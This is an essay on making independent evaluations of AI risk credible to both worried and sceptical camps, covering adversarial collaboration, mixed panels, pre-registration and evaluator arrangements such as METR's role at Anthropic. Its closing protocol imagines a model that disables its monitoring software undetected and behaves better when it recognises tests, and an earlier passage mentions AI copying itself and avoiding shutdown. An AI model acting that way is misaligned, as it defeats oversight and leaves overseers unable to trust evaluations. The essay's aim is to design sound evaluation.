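In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a question and try to agree on what evidence would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the worried participants.

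The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused the change. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that even a top crux would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

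That result limits how much we can expect any METR report to change minds. It also predates the public fight over METR. Sceptics who have since come to see METR as alarmist would presumably change their minds even less after a METR finding, so METR's reputation now affects how useful the crux is. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident changed their estimates.

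The study later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) had a problem with how its participants were selected. Staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and other people in effective altruism suggested the participants who were worried about AI, which a critic of the movement could object to. The sceptics were mostly forecasters, not campaigners for faster AI.

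Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of those who had tried the method said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several in that last group had learned when each side's theory held. An AI evaluator might reasonably aim for a similar result, because a report can be useful without changing anyone's mind.

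A politically mixed panel is a looser arrangement, in which members judge the evidence together without having to design the study. The closest trials come from fact-checking. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans rated 207 news articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with each other. So a balanced group of amateurs can be accurate, at least about news stories.

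There is less evidence that mixed panels earn trust. The social network X adds a note to a misleading post when users who usually disagree with each other rate the note as helpful. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) found that Americans on the left and right trusted such notes more than plain warning labels. But the explanation in the notes seemed to matter more than who had written them.

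An experiment on gender is more encouraging. *All Male Panels?* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2019) found that Americans thought an invented legislative committee's decisions were more legitimate when half its members were women than when all were men, especially if the decision went against women's interests. If political camps react similarly, a reassuring report would seem most legitimate when its signatories include someone prominent for worrying about AI, and a warning when they include a prominent accelerationist. This is still an analogy, because a political camp, unlike a gender, can disown a member who signs a report it dislikes.

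### Fixing the method and hearing both sides

Members of a mixed team could still disagree about the results, each finding flaws in the tests that went against their views. Committing to a method in advance makes this harder. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of this fall, but treatments are unlikely to have become so much worse.

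*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. A report should give the exact model version, the number of test questions, an example question, the scoring method and the uncertainty in the results. It should also state which results would count against its conclusions, whether the evaluators fixed these in advance, how long they had before the model's release, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

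STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test could meet it in full. It would probably reduce actual bias only indirectly, by making it harder for evaluators to explain away a result they had already said would prove their conclusion wrong. Two of its eight authors work at METR and two at SecureBio, both of which evaluate Anthropic, so critics who dislike these organisations may not accept the standard as neutral. Nobody seems to have tested whether partisans find a report more believable when it follows such rules.

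Psychologists have done far more work on whether people accept an unwelcome decision after having their say. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker reported that people in mock disputes thought a procedure fairer when they could present their own case, even if they lost. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task and let some comment on their target before the experimenter set it, some afterwards and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who commented afterwards, when it could change nothing, thought it fairer than those who had no say.

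An evaluator should not exploit that last result by holding consultations for show. Folger and colleagues (1979) found that having a say can backfire when people learn that others also think the outcome unfair, which is likely in a dispute on social media. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a large number of experiments in which people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. Hearing both camps may therefore make METR's work seem fairer to the losing side without making that side like its conclusion.

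There is a stronger case that consulting critics reduces actual bias. Someone who thinks METR is alarmist has good reason to look for tests that make a model seem more dangerous than it is, and may find one that METR's staff missed.

### Four arrangements compared

Companies, governments and evaluators are already trying several arrangements, and each gives a different camp grounds for distrust.

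| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who will probably distrust it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen review | The company | People who want AI slowed down, because the company can drop a harsh reviewer |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by invitation | People who want AI slowed down, because evaluators work beside the staff they assess; people who want it sped up, because evaluators gain influence inside the company |
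| Government institute | The government of the day | Whichever camp the government opposes, and anyone who thinks it is too close to industry |
| Annual audit under Illinois law | Probably the developer, within legal limits | People who want AI sped up, because the state imposes it; people who want it slowed down, if the developer picks and pays |

When a company chooses its reviewers, the terms can be very one-sided. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report on behalf of METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reader can't tell from one published review how many harsher ones a veto might discourage.

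These reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's own report. More generally, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks to test a model, and can usually question it but not examine its inner workings. They argue that with fuller access, evaluators would miss fewer dangers and exaggerate fewer. Both camps therefore have a reason to want fuller access, whatever their opinion of the evaluators.

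Embedding provides more of that access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is easy to check. The terms have also improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis under the October agreement, although it can still redact some evidence.

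Embedding evaluators in a company probably makes their findings more accurate but also increases suspicion of bias. Evaluators learn more by working alongside the company's staff every day, but they also make friends with them. Gyges objected to friendships that METR's staff had formed before the company gave them desks. A second team that works outside the company could check the embedded team's reasoning. Anthropic is talking to further organisations, including Hugging Face, but adding evaluators will not answer the complaint about who chooses them as long as Anthropic selects them all.

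Government institutes don't depend on donors or on invitations to pay their staff, but their priorities can change with the government. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the Trump administration renamed its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People who want AI slowed down could see this as a sign that the institutes now serve industrial policy. Under a president who favoured strict rules, accelerationists would worry that the American institute served the push for regulation. An institute without legal powers also relies on the goodwill of the company whose model it evaluates. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute, like Apollo, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

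More government inspection may achieve little if inspections have no consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes another part of the Gujarat project, which roughly doubled official inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought that too many steps still separated an inspection from any punishment.

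An Illinois law signed in July will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers could not cancel these audits, which removes one of the main objections to METR's position at Anthropic. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies normally do, Illinois will have copied the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Auditors can also check only what the legal standard covers, and developers may release several new models between audits.

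Voluntary agreements leave even more room for reasonable people to read the same contract and disagree about whether a company has kept its word. OpenAI says its contracts with outside assessors fulfil the White House accord that AI companies signed in September. Even Mowshowitz, who criticized the contracts for falling short of Altman's pledge, thinks that claim is plausible.

### A protocol for one contested assessment

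Suppose a company says that its new model would almost never disable its monitoring software without anyone noticing. Campaigners for slower AI don't believe it, and accelerationists think the question is a distraction. An independent fund could pay for an assessment, with the company agreeing in advance to give access and waive any veto.

1. **Agree on the claim.** The company and a representative of each camp settle on a version that tests can contradict: "In realistic tests, the model disables its monitoring undetected less than 1 per cent of the time." The forecasters and worriers in the 2023 study showed that opponents can write such questions together, but no experiment has compared this with letting the evaluator write them alone.

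2. **Choose the team.** Each camp nominates five qualified people, and the fund adds five who have taken no public position. Each camp may strike one name from the other camp's list and one from the fund's. The fund then draws two people from each list by lot and pays all six the same flat fee. Random selection and central payment have experimental support from Gujarat, though only as parts of a package. Striking names is an analogy with how people choose arbitrators, and the mixed membership rests mainly on the studies of fact-checking and gender.

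3. **Clear the avoidable conflicts.** Anyone negotiating for a job with the company, or holding its shares, gives that up or passes the place to the next name drawn. The fund, not the team member, publishes whatever ties remain. Experiments support both parts, but with students and members of the public as the advisers, not professional evaluators.

4. **Hear objections to the plan.** The team publishes a draft of its method and gives the company and both camps two weeks to criticise it. It answers every objection and changes the plan where the critics are right. Experiments show that an early say makes a process seem fairer, but not that the losers will accept the result.

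5. **Fix the method and the verdicts.** The team commits to 300 tests. If the model disables its monitoring undetected in none of them, the claim stands. If it does so seven times or more, the claim fails. Anything from one to six leaves the question open. With a true rate of exactly 1 per cent, chance would produce no cases about 5 per cent of the time and seven or more about 3 per cent of the time, so a wrong verdict in either direction would be rare. Each member also records a private forecast. The support for this step is observational and comes from medicine.

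6. **Run the tests and recheck them.** A separate group, also drawn by lot, rereads the records of 60 randomly chosen tests without seeing the team's scores. If the team had wrongly scored ten tests, the chance that at least one would be among the 60 is about 90 per cent. If it had wrongly scored only one, the chance is 20 per cent. Gujarat supports rechecking, but a scorer's judgement of what counts as "undetected" is less objective than a reading from a chimney.

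7. **Publish the result and the dissent.** The report opens with the verdict that the rule in step 5 produced. It lists every redaction with the reason for it, and gives each member's forecast before and after the tests. Members who disagree write their own sections, which neither the company nor the majority may edit. STREAM asks for disagreements to appear in a report, and courts have long published dissenting opinions, but no trial shows that this increases trust in an AI assessment.

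Suppose the model disables its monitoring undetected three times, which leaves the question open. Nominees from each camp might then raise objections that the next team can check. One of the accelerationists' nominees might write that all three cases involved passwords no real company would leave exposed, and that repeating the tests without them would settle the question. A nominee from the other camp might write that three is probably an undercount, because the model seemed to recognise many of the tests and behaved better as a result.
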